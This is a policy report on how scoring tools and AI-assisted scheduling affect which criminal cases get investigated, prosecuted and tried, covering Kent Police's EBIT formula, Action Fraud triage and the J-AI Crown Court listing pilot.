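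The Crown Court, which hears the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, comes closer to completing as many cases as it receives, but it has a large backlog. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026), it received 120,693 cases in 2025 and completed 114,490. In April to June 2026 it received 28,234 and completed 27,837. It had 80,829 open cases at the end of June, more than twice as many as at the end of 2019 and nearly nine months' work at the current rate.

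According to the Law Society's *Mounting court backlogs continue to deny fair justice for all*, 21,002 of the 80,203 cases open at the end of 2025 had been open for a year or more. The median age of open cases had risen by 23 days, or 14 per cent, in a year, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). Some cases are old because they are complicated, and others because the court heard more urgent ones first.

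### What delay does to a case

For a defendant in custody, a longer wait is itself a serious outcome. Someone who waits 38 weeks for trial instead of two spends 36 more weeks in prison before any verdict, even if they are later acquitted. In England and Wales, custody time limits cap how long a defendant may be held before trial, unless a judge extends the period. Parkinson (2026), in *Correspondence from Stephen Parkinson, Director of Public Prosecutions, dated 16 July 2026*, reported 55 failures to comply in 2025/26, or 0.51 per cent of the cases with a limit. Courts and prosecutors evidently take these deadlines seriously, but a low failure rate does not mean short waits, because judges can grant extensions. Meeting the deadlines can also delay the trials of defendants on bail.

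It is harder to show that delay makes victims and witnesses give up. The Victims' Commissioner (2025), the official who represents victims' interests in England and Wales, argued that it does in a written submission to Parliament's Justice Select Committee, citing some trials listed for 2029, some victims withdrawing, and rising withdrawals in rape cases. The Commissioner's *Justice delayed* links repeated delays to low confidence and disengagement. The Law Gazette reported that 48 per cent of surveyed victims with a trial date had seen it change at least once. Of those 70 victims, 26 per cent, or only about 18 people, had seen it change four or more times.

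National figures show no steady rise in withdrawals. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) counts prosecutions that stop after charge because the victim no longer supports the case or cannot support it. These made up 2.8 per cent of completed prosecutions in both April to June and July to September 2025, 2.6 per cent in October to December 2025, and 2.7 per cent, or 3,321 cases, in January to March 2026.

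Withdrawals are much more common in domestic abuse cases, at 11.7 per cent in the latest quarter, and in adult rape cases, at 11.3 per cent. The adult rape figure was 7.4 per cent a quarter earlier. The Victims' Commissioner's *Victim attrition falls but progress is fragile* reported that it also fell from 11.2 to 7.9 per cent in late 2024. The Crown Court backlog grew in 2024 and 2025, so a longer queue does not explain these swings. The latest adult rape figure also represents only 93 withdrawals.

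These percentages would poorly measure the effect of delay even if they moved with the backlog. A withdrawal can end a case quickly, while a case that continues to trial may take years to enter the figures. In early 2026 the CPS recorded 2,100 new adult rape prosecutions and 822 completed ones, so the completed cases may not be typical of those still waiting. (Its live caseload rose by only 349, which suggests that these counts, like those in Zacatecas, miss some exits.) In some cases, a victim's existing reluctance may also have caused the delay. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar cases whose waits differed by chance.

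The effect on pleas is just as uncertain. A defendant on bail might refuse to plead guilty in the hope that a witness drops out, while one in custody might plead guilty to get released sooner. Cracked trials are those that do not go ahead and need no new date, often because the defendant has pleaded guilty or the prosecution has dropped the case. Their share of Crown Court trials fell slightly, from 34 per cent in 2019 to 31 per cent in 2025, while the backlog doubled. The category includes both guilty pleas and abandoned prosecutions, so the fall does not show whether defendants changed their behaviour. A government-commissioned review proposed piloting later plea hearings to give the parties more time to talk. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026), the judges replied that they had seen no reliable evidence that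 this would produce more guilty pleas.

The share of Crown Court trials that didn't go ahead on the day and needed a new date rose much more clearly, from 16 per cent in 2019 to 25 per cent in 2025. Each time, witnesses go home and the case returns to the queue. These trials partly cause the backlog and may also result from it.

The closest thing to an experiment is a change in judges' workloads in Israeli civil courts. In 2012 the courts appointed six senior registrars in two of six magistrates' court districts, for reasons unrelated to the judges' performance. This substantially cut the civil caseload per judge in those districts. Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, found that judges then put more resources into each case and that plaintiffs were more likely to win. This is good evidence that attention can change results, and low-ranked cases lack attention. It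 does not isolate the effect of waiting, and it may not carry over to criminal cases. The Los Angeles career-criminal unit spent several times the usual hours on each case without a detectable effect on convictions.

### The order that was already there

A good reply to the argument from scarcity is that offices had a capacity cut-off before they had the software, and some cases would have missed it anyway. An office without a ranking tool still handles cases in some order, which may come from arrival dates, habit or pressure. The fair comparison is therefore between the tool's order and the one it would replace.

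Perhaps nobody chose the old order. In Washington, D.C., senior prosecutors thought they were giving repeat offenders priority until INSLAW's data suggested otherwise. An order can also arise from lobbying. In the economic model in *Time Allocation and Task Juggling* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2014), clients or colleagues each lobby a worker to start their project first, and the worker ends up with too many projects open at once. In a prosecutor's office, the equivalent might be a victim's lawyer who calls every week. A scoring formula would at least apply the same rule to victims without a lawyer.

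Other offices have a considered order. Older listing rules in England and Wales, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Criminal Practice Directions* (2015), already gave priority to young defendants and to cases with young or vulnerable witnesses. The 2026 rules go further. The judge must place each Crown Court case in a tier according to the "human impact of delay", which includes the effect on the people involved and on the quality of the evidence. Most cases fall into four tiers:

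| Tier | Type of case | Usual trial date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any case involving a death, or a highly vulnerable victim, witness or defendant | Fixed |
| 2 | Cases that delay is likely to harm, such as those that depend on witnesses' memories; most sexual offences; trials of more than five days | Fixed |
| 3 | Other cases that need evidence from ordinary witnesses | Flexible, within a week |
| 4 | Cases that rest mainly on police or documentary evidence | Flexible, within a week |

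Three more tiers cover cases for High Court judges, terrorism cases and economic crime. The judge must take into account whether the defendant is in custody, but that alone does not determine the tier.

A tool that predicted which trials would finish soonest would order these cases very differently. It might move a simple case based on documents to the top and a complicated one that depends on a frightened witness to the bottom. The review had also asked for an objective weighting for each factor, in a form that could easily be turned into a digital listing tool. The judges responded with tiers that leave the weighing to a judge, though they are working with the courts service on listing software.

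The rules also limit how long a low-priority case can keep losing its place. If a trial waits longer than the judge expected, the delay counts in favour of raising its priority. If the court runs out of time for a trial, a judge must consider giving it higher priority or a fixed date. The strict queue in the courtroom example and a weekly ranking by likelihood of finishing have no such protection. A ranking can keep the same kind of case at the back indefinitely, whereas a case handled in arrival order only moves forward, so ranking may be worse for those cases even if it improves the office's total.

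### What happens when judges change the order

In the courtroom example, priorities only moved delay from one group to another. Research on Italian courts suggests that a better order can also reduce delay overall. *Don't spread yourself too thin* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2010) illustrates this with two jobs that each need ten days' work. Someone who does one after the other finishes them on days 10 and 20, an average of 15 days. Someone who alternates between them daily finishes them on days 19 and 20, an average of 19.5 days, although the total work is the same.

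Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015), in *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*, studied Italian judges who received the same workload through a lottery. Judges who worked on more trials at once took longer to complete their cases. The lottery helps rule out the explanation that slower judges received harder files. Working on more trials at once had no apparent effect on the share of decisions the parties appealed.

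*Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary* (Bray, Coviello and colleagues, 2016) describes a field experiment that changed how judges in Rome's labour court of appeals ordered their hearings. Cases needed 2.3 hearings on average, and judges usually booked the next hearing only when the current one took place, so each hearing went to the end of a calendar about nine months long. From January 2011, six judges instead estimated how many hearings each new case would need and booked them all at the start, at least six weeks apart. The study compared them with 44 judges who kept the old method.

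The new order worked because a case that had already begun was more likely to finish at its next hearing. The chance of finishing was 29 per cent at the first hearing, 37 per cent at the second and 45 per cent at the third. The judges also forgot less because the gaps between hearings were shorter. Bray and colleagues estimate that the change shortened the average case by 111 days, or 12 per cent.

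That figure is relative to the other judges, because the whole court was slowing down. The average wait before each hearing rose from 333 to 356 days for the six judges, but from 264 to 336 for the rest. The six were not chosen at random, since the president of their section had asked for the experiment and persuaded the others to join. To test whether a result from so few judges could be due to chance, Bray and colleagues randomly relabelled the judges 10,000 times. After they allowed for fixed differences between judges and months, only 368 of the relabelled groups showed stronger effects on both the chance of finishing and the waiting time. This is fairly strong evidence that order affects speed, at least in civil appeals.

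The evidence on the quality of rulings is weaker. The rate of appeals to Italy's supreme court fell by 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points relative to the rate for the other judges, depending on what the analysis controlled for. The data covered only cases that finished by January 2012, just over a year after the change, so slower cases were missing.

None of these judges used a predictive tool, and a randomised trial in Peru suggests that software does not always order cases better than people do. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at the country's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up either by managers or by an algorithm. On-time completion was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. Managers evidently used knowledge that the algorithm lacked.

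The researchers also attached suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. The dates were only suggestions, but they changed which cases the analysts finished on time. Some of that gain may have come about because analysts finished fewer cases without a date on time.

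## Which reported crimes are investigated when a score screens them first?

Prosecutors and courts can only rank the cases that reach them. Police drop many reported crimes after a first look, and in the 1970s American researchers began building scores to help decide which ones to drop. If the police close an assault report a day after it arrives, no prosecutor will normally see it, so a screening score can lead police to close a case before any of the rankings described so far would apply.

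### The first solvability factors

Solvability factors are facts in a first crime report, such as a named suspect, that make the case more likely to be solved. *Felony Investigation Decision Models* (Johnson and Healy, 1978) describes a method that gives each item of information a numerical weight and combines the weights to predict the outcome. The Stanford Research Institute had developed models of this kind for burglary and robbery, and Johnson and Healy applied them to cases in Minnesota. The idea had already reached police managers through a June 1977 manual from the National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice, part of the US Department of Justice. The manual included a chapter on case screening and instructions for a crime report form designed by the Rochester police.

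*Managing case assignments* (Eck, 1979) replicated the burglary model for the Police Executive Research Forum, an American research organisation. A replication tests whether the same facts predict solved burglaries in other places, but it can't establish that low-scoring burglaries are impossible to solve. If detectives everywhere neglect reports without a suspect, a model that scores those reports low will predict well everywhere.

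### How EBIT scores an assault

Eck's work was one source of the variables tested for the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT). Kent Police, in south-east England, introduced the tool across the force in January 2018. *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)* (McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues, 2020) describes the version for minor assaults and public order offences. This version excludes domestic abuse, hate crime and more serious assaults. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Kent Police, including Pughsley, who was its chief constable. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported in *Kent PEEL 2018* that the force used EBIT for four types of crime, but never when the victim was vulnerable.

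After the first enquiries, someone in the control room answers eight questions about the case. Each "yes" adds a weight:

| Fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| There is a named suspect | 3.464 |
| The victim supports prosecution | 2.387 |
| There is forensic evidence | 1.904 |
| The victim or a witness reported the incident within 28 days | 1.606 |
| There is evidence from the police | 1.413 |
| There is useful CCTV footage | 0.676 |
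| The case is linked to others | 0.629 |
| There is a cooperative witness | 0.380 |

The software adds up the weights and subtracts 6.758 to get a total, *x*. It then converts *x* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula *1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)*. If the score is at least 0.5, the software recommends further investigation.

Suppose a man reports the day after a fight that his neighbour punched him, and he wants the police to prosecute. The case scores 0.67 and goes forward. If he had waited five weeks to report it, it would score 0.29. If he had reported it promptly but could not name his attacker, it would score 0.15, even with CCTV footage and a cooperative witness. If he had named his attacker and there were footage and a witness, but he did not support prosecution, it would score 0.35.

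Before recommending that a low-scoring case be closed, the software requests more information, such as whether the victim has suffered other crimes in the past year, whether the suspect was in a position of trust, and whether the suspect is on bail. Some answers send the case straight to a supervisor on their own, while others do so only in pairs. Otherwise the software recommends closing the case unless more evidence turns up. It does not show the control room the score.

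McFadzien and colleagues left out whether the victim had been drinking and who had reported the crime, although both had some predictive value. They thought the public would not accept a tool that treated drunk victims differently from sober ones. So even this fairly simple formula involved a choice between accuracy and fairness.

A score of 0.5, the threshold, corresponds to roughly a one-in-eight chance that the police will solve the case, rather than an even chance. The model was trained on 482 solved and 522 unsolved cases from 2016, but unsolved cases outnumbered solved ones by more than seven to one that year. Correcting for this difference means multiplying the odds implied by the score by about 0.14.

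### What EBIT saves and what it misses

McFadzien and colleagues tested the formula on another 931 cases from 2016, of which the police had solved 139. A case counted as solved if it ended in a charge, a caution, a penalty notice or a community resolution (an informal settlement). EBIT would have recommended 289 cases for investigation, including 113 of the solved ones. It would have screened out the other 642, or 69 per cent.

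On these figures, the force could have kept 81 per cent of its solved cases with 31 per cent of the investigations. It would have lost 26 solved cases, about one for every 25 it screened out. McFadzien and colleagues describe this as an error rate of about 3 per cent, because they divide the 26 by all 931 cases. The 26 are 19 per cent of the cases that the police had solved, which is the more relevant figure for a victim whose attacker could have been caught.

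Overall accuracy is a poor guide to EBIT's usefulness. EBIT was right in about 78 per cent of the test cases, but a rule that predicted failure every time would have been right in about 85 per cent. That rule would have been useless because it would have recommended no investigations.

In the first half of 2018, Kent Police used EBIT on 7,947 live cases, and the model allocated 3,427 of them (43 per cent) for further investigation. Police solved only 175 of those, about 5 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in the test. Changes in recording rules were adding many more minor assaults without increasing the number solved, which could explain part of the fall but probably not all of it. The score still helped to order the allocated cases, as police solved those in the highest-scoring quarter 2.7 times as often as those in the lowest.

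There is a reasonable case for screening despite these errors, because keeping hopeless cases open often leaves every victim waiting. When HMICFRS visited Kent in 2018, a new computer system had left about 2,000 crimes waiting for allocation, with delays of around 14 days. An investigation of a minor assault can require an arrest and several interviews, and a detective who spends a day on a case with no leads has a day less for a stabbing. An early decision also lets the police be honest with victims instead of promising an investigation that won't succeed.

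The other main benefit is consistency. Without a common rule, whether an assault gets a detective may depend on which officer reads the report or where in the county it happened. With EBIT, staff answer the same questions each time, and a supervisor can check the answers later. McFadzien and colleagues argue that this removes differences between officers and areas, but they do not measure how much officers disagreed before or after. Staff still have to judge whether a witness counts as cooperative.

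*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a British workshop with 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics. Small groups rated the risk of using AI to advise on whether to continue an investigation. Of the five groups that rated this use, three called the risk unacceptable and two called it medium. The objectors worried about bias and about people gaming the system, and some thought that deciding whether to investigate was part of the bare minimum police should do themselves.

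It is unclear whether Kent still uses EBIT. Jorgensen and colleagues presented it to the workshop as an example of a deployed tool. Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022) also listed it in *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*, but warned that forces might have stopped using some of the tools in their survey. The developer, Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing, says on its undated *Research and Consultancy* page that it has built similar tools for Kent, Dyfed-Powys, West Yorkshire, and Avon and Somerset, but does not say which are in use.

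### Fraud reports that only a computer assesses

EBIT starts with a person reading the report, but Action Fraud, the UK's national reporting centre for fraud and cybercrime until December 2025, received too many reports for that. *The scale and drivers of attrition in reported fraud and cyber crime*, a Home Office study (Scholes, 2018), describes how a computer linked reports that shared details such as a bank account number, then scored each linked group by whether it contained useful leads, such as the suspect's account, telephone number or vehicle registration. Staff called crime reviewers read the groups that scored above a threshold and decided which to send to a police force. Separate rules sent some other reports to a reviewer whatever their score, including any with a loss of more than £100,000.

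Scholes found that 44 per cent of the 115,991 crimes reported between April and September 2013 reached a reviewer. Reviewers forwarded about 41 per cent of those, or roughly 18 per cent of all reports, to a police force or another agency. The score was better than the separate rules at finding cases that reviewers thought worth forwarding, but it depended on how well someone had filled in the form. If a victim typed the fraudster's telephone number in the wrong box, the computer could miss it, and victims could not correct a report after submitting it.

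Wallace (2018), in *Fraud*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, reported that the automated system alone assessed 181,496 of 294,984 reports in 2017/18, or 62 per cent, up from 50 per cent two years earlier. Over that period the number of reports rose by 26 per cent, while the number that a reviewer assessed fell slightly, from 117,179 to 113,488, so reports that only the computer assessed accounted for all of the growth. Wallace also stated that "No reports are dismissed by a computer system", but these figures make that hard to accept as a description of what happened in practice.

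A low-scoring report stayed in the system, where it could help to link later reports about the same fraudster. A City of London Police commander told the consumer organisation Which? that staff eventually reviewed the "vast majority" of the remaining reports. The force later conceded that a minority might never be read by anyone, which for those victims would differ little in practice from a formal dismissal.

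The score was only one reason few frauds led to a prosecution. In the year to March 2025, according to Which?, police forces received 50,715 fraud offences to investigate, 4 per cent of those recorded, and 5,530 of these led to a charge or summons. A new service replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025 (Serious Fraud Office, *Report Fraud*). It also has a new system for analysing reports, according to Moran (2025) in *National fraud reporting service revamped*. The City of London Police say the service will identify serious and complex cases for specialist investigation. It is unclear how the service scores the rest, or whether a person now reads every report.

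### Tips that wait and posts that disappear

The FBI receives about 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, according to The Washington Times (2024), and some concern violence that has not happened yet. The bureau uses a tool called Complaint Lead Value Probability, which the Department of Justice lists in its inventory of AI systems. The tool uses the text of an electronic tip, or a summary of a call, to estimate the probability that it is a valuable lead. Valuable leads include tips that reveal a threat to life and tips that staff would refer to another agency. In 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, wrote that every tip receives such a score, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*.

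The FBI's handling of a low-scoring message depends on how it arrived. According to the official descriptions in FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*, calls and electronic tips with the highest scores go to the front of the queue for human review. Low-scoring tips wait longer, but an FBI official has said that a person still assesses every one. For social media posts directed to the FBI, the system forwards only those above a threshold for review, so the software in effect makes the decision on the rest.

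A September 2019 internal email obtained by FedScoop suggests that the FBI had also considered a stricter process for tips. An IT specialist warned that two tips from a small test "would have been closed in the new workflow" and that the algorithm would not catch everything. The email mentions avoiding "multiple reviews on junk tips", so one person may still have reviewed each tip before it was closed. The email does not show how the FBI handles low-scoring tips today.

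Cynthia Kaiser, an FBI cyber official, described another arrangement in 2024, in which the software reviews tips after a person has looked at them. This is a safer use of the same kind of model because a low score could not keep a tip from being read. A high score could also bring back a tip that someone had wrongly set aside.

### How a score confirms itself

Screening can also damage the records that a police force needs to check its score. A report that nobody investigates is usually recorded as unsolved, the same as one where the investigation failed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the data show whether a case could be solved only for cases that someone tried to solve.

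Suppose a force receives 1,000 reports of theft from cars and 1,000 of theft from sheds each year. Detectives would solve 20 per cent of either type if they investigated them all. In the past, though, they investigated 80 per cent of the car thefts and only 10 per cent of the shed thefts, without regard to the evidence in each report. The force now trains a model on all 2,000 reports and investigates any type with a predicted solution rate of at least 10 per cent:

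| | Theft from cars | Theft from sheds |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable reports each year | 200 | 200 |
| Investigated in year 1 | 800 | 100 |
| Solved in year 1 | 160 | 20 |
| Solution rate the first model learns | 16% | 2% |
| Investigated in year 2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Solved in year 2 | 200 | 0 |
| Solution rate the next model learns | 20% | 0% |

The first model counts the 900 shed thefts that nobody investigated as failures, so it predicts that only 2 per cent of shed thefts are solvable. The force stops investigating them and solves none. When it retrains the model on the new data, the prediction falls to zero. The force now misses 200 solvable shed thefts, but its records don't show this. They seem to confirm the prediction, and they show more crimes solved overall, 200 instead of 180, because the force does more investigations.

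Training only on investigated cases would help in year 1, because detectives solved 20 per cent of the cases they investigated in both groups. It works here because they chose which shed thefts to investigate without regard to the evidence. If they had picked the 100 most promising reports, the model would overestimate the chance of solving the rest. In year 2 the model has no investigated shed thefts to learn from, so the method cannot work.

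EBIT's original data were better than this, because the unsolved cases had all been investigated to some extent. But officers put more effort into some cases than others, and Jorgensen and colleagues note that the training data reflect this. HMICFRS found that Kent officers were very likely to close a case if the victim was not fully engaged, sometimes without contacting the suspect. Inspectors thought officers could have done more in some of these cases. EBIT gives victim support its second-largest weight, and part of that weight may reflect how readily officers closed cases without that support.

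Other predictors can have the same problem. In a Cambridge thesis on solvability, Olphin found that a visit by a forensic investigator was a powerful but underused predictor. Police decide which cases get a visit, so a visit may predict success partly because they choose cases they were already taking seriously.

McFadzien and colleagues show that when EBIT was in live use, police solved very few cases with scores below 0.5. However, the force had not investigated most of those cases further, though staff later reopened a few because CCTV footage or a suspect's name came to light. The low solution rate could therefore mean that the score was accurate, or only that the force had followed it.

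### Investigating some low-scoring cases anyway

A force can separate these explanations by investigating a random sample of cases, whatever their score. In the shed theft example, it could pick 100 of the 1,000 reports at random and investigate them fully. It would expect to solve about 20, with the usual margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. That is enough to show that a prediction of zero, or even 2 per cent, is badly wrong.

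To correct the training data, the force should count each sampled case ten times, because each had a one-in-ten chance of selection and so represents ten shed thefts. It should leave out the other 900 instead of recording them as failures. The 20 solved cases then represent 200, which is the correct total.

*Hold them or fold them* (McFadzien and Sherman, 2021) reports a test in which Kent Police fully investigated 788 randomly selected cases of minor non-domestic violence. Police solved 19 of the 360 cases that EBIT recommended for investigation (5.3 per cent) and three of the 428 it would have screened out (0.7 per cent). This is much better evidence for EBIT than the live results, because the police investigated both groups.

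With only three solved cases among the 428, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2 per cent. If the rate was similar in the first half of 2018, about 30 of the 4,520 cases that EBIT did not automatically allocate would have been solvable, though anything from six to 90 would fit the data. Three cases are also far too few to show whether the score fails more often for a particular group of victims or type of evidence.

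Random selection also doesn't change how detectives work. Detectives who close a case as soon as the victim stops supporting it will do the same with a randomly selected case, which will still count as unsolvable. A stricter test would hide the score from detectives and set a minimum amount of work for every case, such as contacting the suspect and collecting any footage.

The main drawback of investigating a sample of low-scoring cases is the detectives' time it takes. In Kent's sample, it took about 143 investigations of low-scoring cases to solve one, compared with 19 for recommended cases. A force could reasonably decide that it doesn't have time for hundreds of these investigations every year. It could sample fewer cases and combine several years' results, but would then take longer to notice if the score had stopped working.

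A first check of fraud reports would be much quicker, because a reviewer only has to read each report to see whether it contains a usable lead. At ten minutes each, 1,000 randomly chosen low-scoring reports would take about 167 hours. The results would show how often a person would have sent a low-scoring report to the police, but not how many of the reports could end in a charge.

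## What changes when AI helps to schedule criminal trials?

After police investigate a crime and prosecutors bring charges, the case joins another queue, for a judge and a courtroom. The Crown Court in England and Wales had more than 80,000 open cases in mid-2026. *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* reported in February 2026 that the worst-affected courts were listing trials into 2030. Sir Brian Leveson, the retired judge who led the government-commissioned review, recommended using AI to help with listing. The courts service is now testing an AI listing assistant, J-AI, which is meant to estimate how long trials will take. A trial's likely length can affect when the trial happens and whose trial the court postpones, although it has no bearing on whether the defendant is guilty.

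### How a trial gets its date

When a case reaches the Crown Court, a judge holds a plea and trial preparation hearing. If the case is going to trial, the judge puts it in one of the priority tiers, and the lawyers estimate how many court days it will need, including time for the jury to deliberate. A listing officer, a member of the court staff, then looks for a gap of that length. To give a fixed date, the court must be highly confident that a judge and courtroom will be free, but a reasonable expectation is enough for a flexible date.

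The court publishes an advance list four weeks before the trial week. Court staff then meet prosecutors and the witness care unit to check which trials are ready, and a firmer list follows two weeks before that week.

Courts often list more trials than they can hear, because many collapse at the last minute. Only about 44 per cent of Crown Court trials started as planned in 2025, after allowing for those that cracked or needed a new date. A court that booked one trial per courtroom would often have empty rooms, but if it books two per courtroom and both are ready, one set of witnesses goes home. Leveson found that over-listing leads to ineffective trials and wastes resources everywhere, and that courts had no consistent approach to listing.

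The new rules still allow over-listing. The court must consider how likely each case is to collapse and what will happen to the people involved if it runs out of time. It must also tell them clearly what kind of listing they have. Courts may no longer use the terms "floater" and "backer", which lawyers used for trials that had to wait for a courtroom to come free.

### Why judges control the list

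Judges are formally responsible for listing criminal cases. Under a 2004 agreement between the Lord Chief Justice and the government, summarised in the *Criminal Practice Directions XIII Listing* (2015), they decide which court takes a case and which judge hears it, working with the courts service. The government runs that service and also funds the prosecutors who appear in most Crown Court trials. If ministers controlled the list, they could choose when the state's own cases were heard and by which judge.

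In the 2026 rules, the Judiciary of England and Wales gives the broader reason that the timing and priority of cases "directly affect the fairness of proceedings". Warren and colleagues' taxonomy gives automated scheduling the lowest risk rating, which is hard to reconcile with that reason.

In practice, judges delegate much of the scheduling to listing officers, who run the list from day to day under the court's senior judge. Listing officers can change a trial date if both sides agree, in circumstances set by the senior judge. They can also move most Tier 3 and Tier 4 trials to another court in the region without asking a judge. A forecast from J-AI would therefore often go to a listing officer who needs to fill the court's diary, and that officer would in effect decide whether to rely on it.

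### From recommendation to pilot

In recommendation 92, Leveson asked the judges for a national listing framework. Recommendations 94 and 95 concerned new scheduling technology, particularly AI. According to LexisNexis, he proposed a national scheduling tool that would combine all the listing data in the Common Platform, the criminal courts' digital case system. He described what the technology should be able to do without naming products.

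In a written statement on 24 February 2026, *Court Modernisation* (UK Parliament, 2026), the government supported the framework and announced that pilots of a new tool, J-AI, had begun at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts. The tool is meant to give listing officers a better idea of how long each case is likely to take. The statement describes the existing system as local listing on pen and paper. The New Law Journal reported that J-AI was based on technology the NHS uses to cut waiting times, and that the government would roll it out nationally as soon as possible if the pilot succeeded.

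In *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, a press release of 9 June, the government announced a different use for AI. It said judges were planning to use a new tool to identify trial-ready cases and group similar hearings. It is unclear whether this is J-AI with extra functions or a separate product. A tool that picks out ready cases starts to recommend which should go first, whereas an estimate of a trial's length leaves that choice to the court.

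The Judiciary of England and Wales sounded more cautious in its July response to Leveson, which describes work with the courts service to "explore" how AI could assist judges and listing officers. The response covers recommendation 92 but has no separate answer to 94 or 95. The criminal justice agencies had also agreed that AI must assist human decisions and not replace them.

No results from Preston or Isleworth appear to be public, and there is no sign of a national rollout. On 12 October, the government responded to all 180 of Leveson's recommendations. The Ministry of Justice's announcement, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), covers video hearings and new case coordinators but does not mention the listing tool.

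### From a forecast to a date

A listing officer reserves as many days as the trial is forecast to take, then sets the date by finding a long enough gap in the court's schedule. Suppose a court has a three-day gap in March and no five-day gap until September. A trial that needs three days could start in March, but if the forecast is five days, it waits until September, even though nobody has given it a low priority.

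The forecast could also change a case's priority directly. A trial about forged invoices that rests mainly on documents would normally be in Tier 4, with a flexible date, if it were expected to last five days. At six days it would move to Tier 2, which includes any trial expected to last more than five days, and it would usually get a fixed date. Moving it to another court would then need the approval of the senior judges at both courts. The extra day on the estimate can also mean a later slot. It is unclear whether judges will see J-AI's forecasts when they choose the tier.

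If the forecasts are systematically wrong, different people bear the cost depending on the direction of the error. Imagine a courtroom that sits for 240 days a year and hears trials that all take exactly three days. It cannot use other courtrooms, fill gaps at short notice or carry trials over to the next year:

| Forecast for each trial | Trials booked | Trials heard | Empty days | Trials not reached |
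|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (correct) | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 days (too long) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 days (too short) | 120 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

When the forecasts are too long, every trial on the list goes ahead on time, but 20 other cases miss out on a date they could have had that year, and the people in them have no way of knowing. When the forecasts are too short, the courtroom is always busy, but 40 groups of defendants, victims and witnesses prepare for a trial that the court cannot hear. Those with flexible dates are more likely to lose their place, since the court has promised them less. If the court doesn't reach a trial with a flexible date, it should normally give that trial a fixed date next time.

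Forecasts that underestimate trial length would disrupt real courts less than the table suggests, because some of the booked trials will collapse anyway. The effect is somewhat like over-listing, where a court books more trials than it has time to hear.

Forecasts that are right on average also cause delays. Suppose the court books trials back to back in three-day slots, and each one takes two, three or four days with equal probability. A trial can't begin before its date, because its witnesses aren't there yet. An overrun pushes the next trial back, while an early finish helps only if the court is already running late. By the sixth trial, the average start is about one day late. Booking four days for every trial would prevent this but leave the courtroom empty a quarter of the time.

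Someone has to choose between those two outcomes. If the software shows only one number per trial, the choice may already be built into its settings, and a listing officer may not notice. If it showed a range, such as "probably three days, with a one-in-five chance of five", the court could decide how much spare time to leave.

The errors may also be larger for some kinds of trial than others. Trials with an interpreter, or with an intermediary who helps a vulnerable witness to communicate, plausibly take longer than similar trials. If the software's forecasts don't account for this, those trials will overrun. A court will rarely stop a jury trial halfway through, so the people in the next case will bear much of the delay. An average accuracy figure would not reveal these errors, since forecasts too long for simple trials could cancel out forecasts too short for complicated ones.

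### What the software would need to know

Lawyers already have to supply realistic estimates, and the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Practitioners* (2026) particularly emphasises them. Software could help check these estimates. A barrister may be too optimistic, or may add a day to be safe, while a model trained on thousands of past trials could show how long similar ones took. But the barrister may know that the two sides are about to agree most of the evidence.

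Court records may not be good enough to predict how long trials will take. The Institute for Government, discussing Leveson's proposals to reduce jury trials, found that data for modelling such changes are often very poor where they exist at all. The records also have a selective labels problem, as police solvability scores do. A court can record a trial's full length only if the trial runs to the end, and more than half of those listed in 2025 did not start as planned. A model trained only on completed trials would predict how long a trial lasts if it goes ahead, but a listing officer also needs to know how likely it is to go ahead. A five-day trial with an even chance of collapsing before it starts will use two and a half days of court time on average, but any one such trial will use either five days or none.

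An estimate of a trial's length can also affect the trial itself. The rules require the lawyers to manage the case so that it finishes within the estimate or the judge's timetable, and the court may ask how long they will spend questioning each witness. If a court accepts a forecast of three days for a trial that needs four, a defence lawyer might cut questions to fit. The trial would then finish on time and the forecast would look accurate. This is the most direct way a scheduling tool could change a verdict, and the court's records would probably not show that it had happened.

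### Putting ready cases first

A trial is ready when the evidence, witnesses and lawyers are all in place. Under the existing rules, a court may list a trial only if it is ready or should be ready by its date, and the lawyers must certify this when the court directs. Software that identified ready cases could reduce the number of trials that fail on the day. It could also help to fill a courtroom when another trial collapses, and few people would object to a ready case replacing one whose main witness is abroad.

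It is less clear that readiness should generally decide which cases go first. Cases with expert evidence, large amounts of phone data or a traumatised complainant will often take longer to prepare, and many of them belong in the higher tiers because delay would do more harm. A rule that favoured ready cases would tend to move simpler ones ahead of them. The people who wait longer may also have no control over what causes the delay. For example, a defendant may spend extra months in prison because the prosecution is late with a forensic report.

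Leveson wrote that some defendants try to delay their trial in the hope that victims and witnesses will withdraw. If unready cases simply move down the list, a defendant on bail could get a later date when their lawyers are slow to answer letters.

A court could also use the same prediction to identify cases that need help getting ready. The government is spending up to £5 million to put case coordinators in every Crown Court, where they will work with judges and lawyers to sort out problems early. The coordinators could start with the cases most likely to be unready. This would suit the aim of the new rules better than using the prediction only to pick the easiest cases to hear, although it would do less to fill an empty courtroom at short notice.

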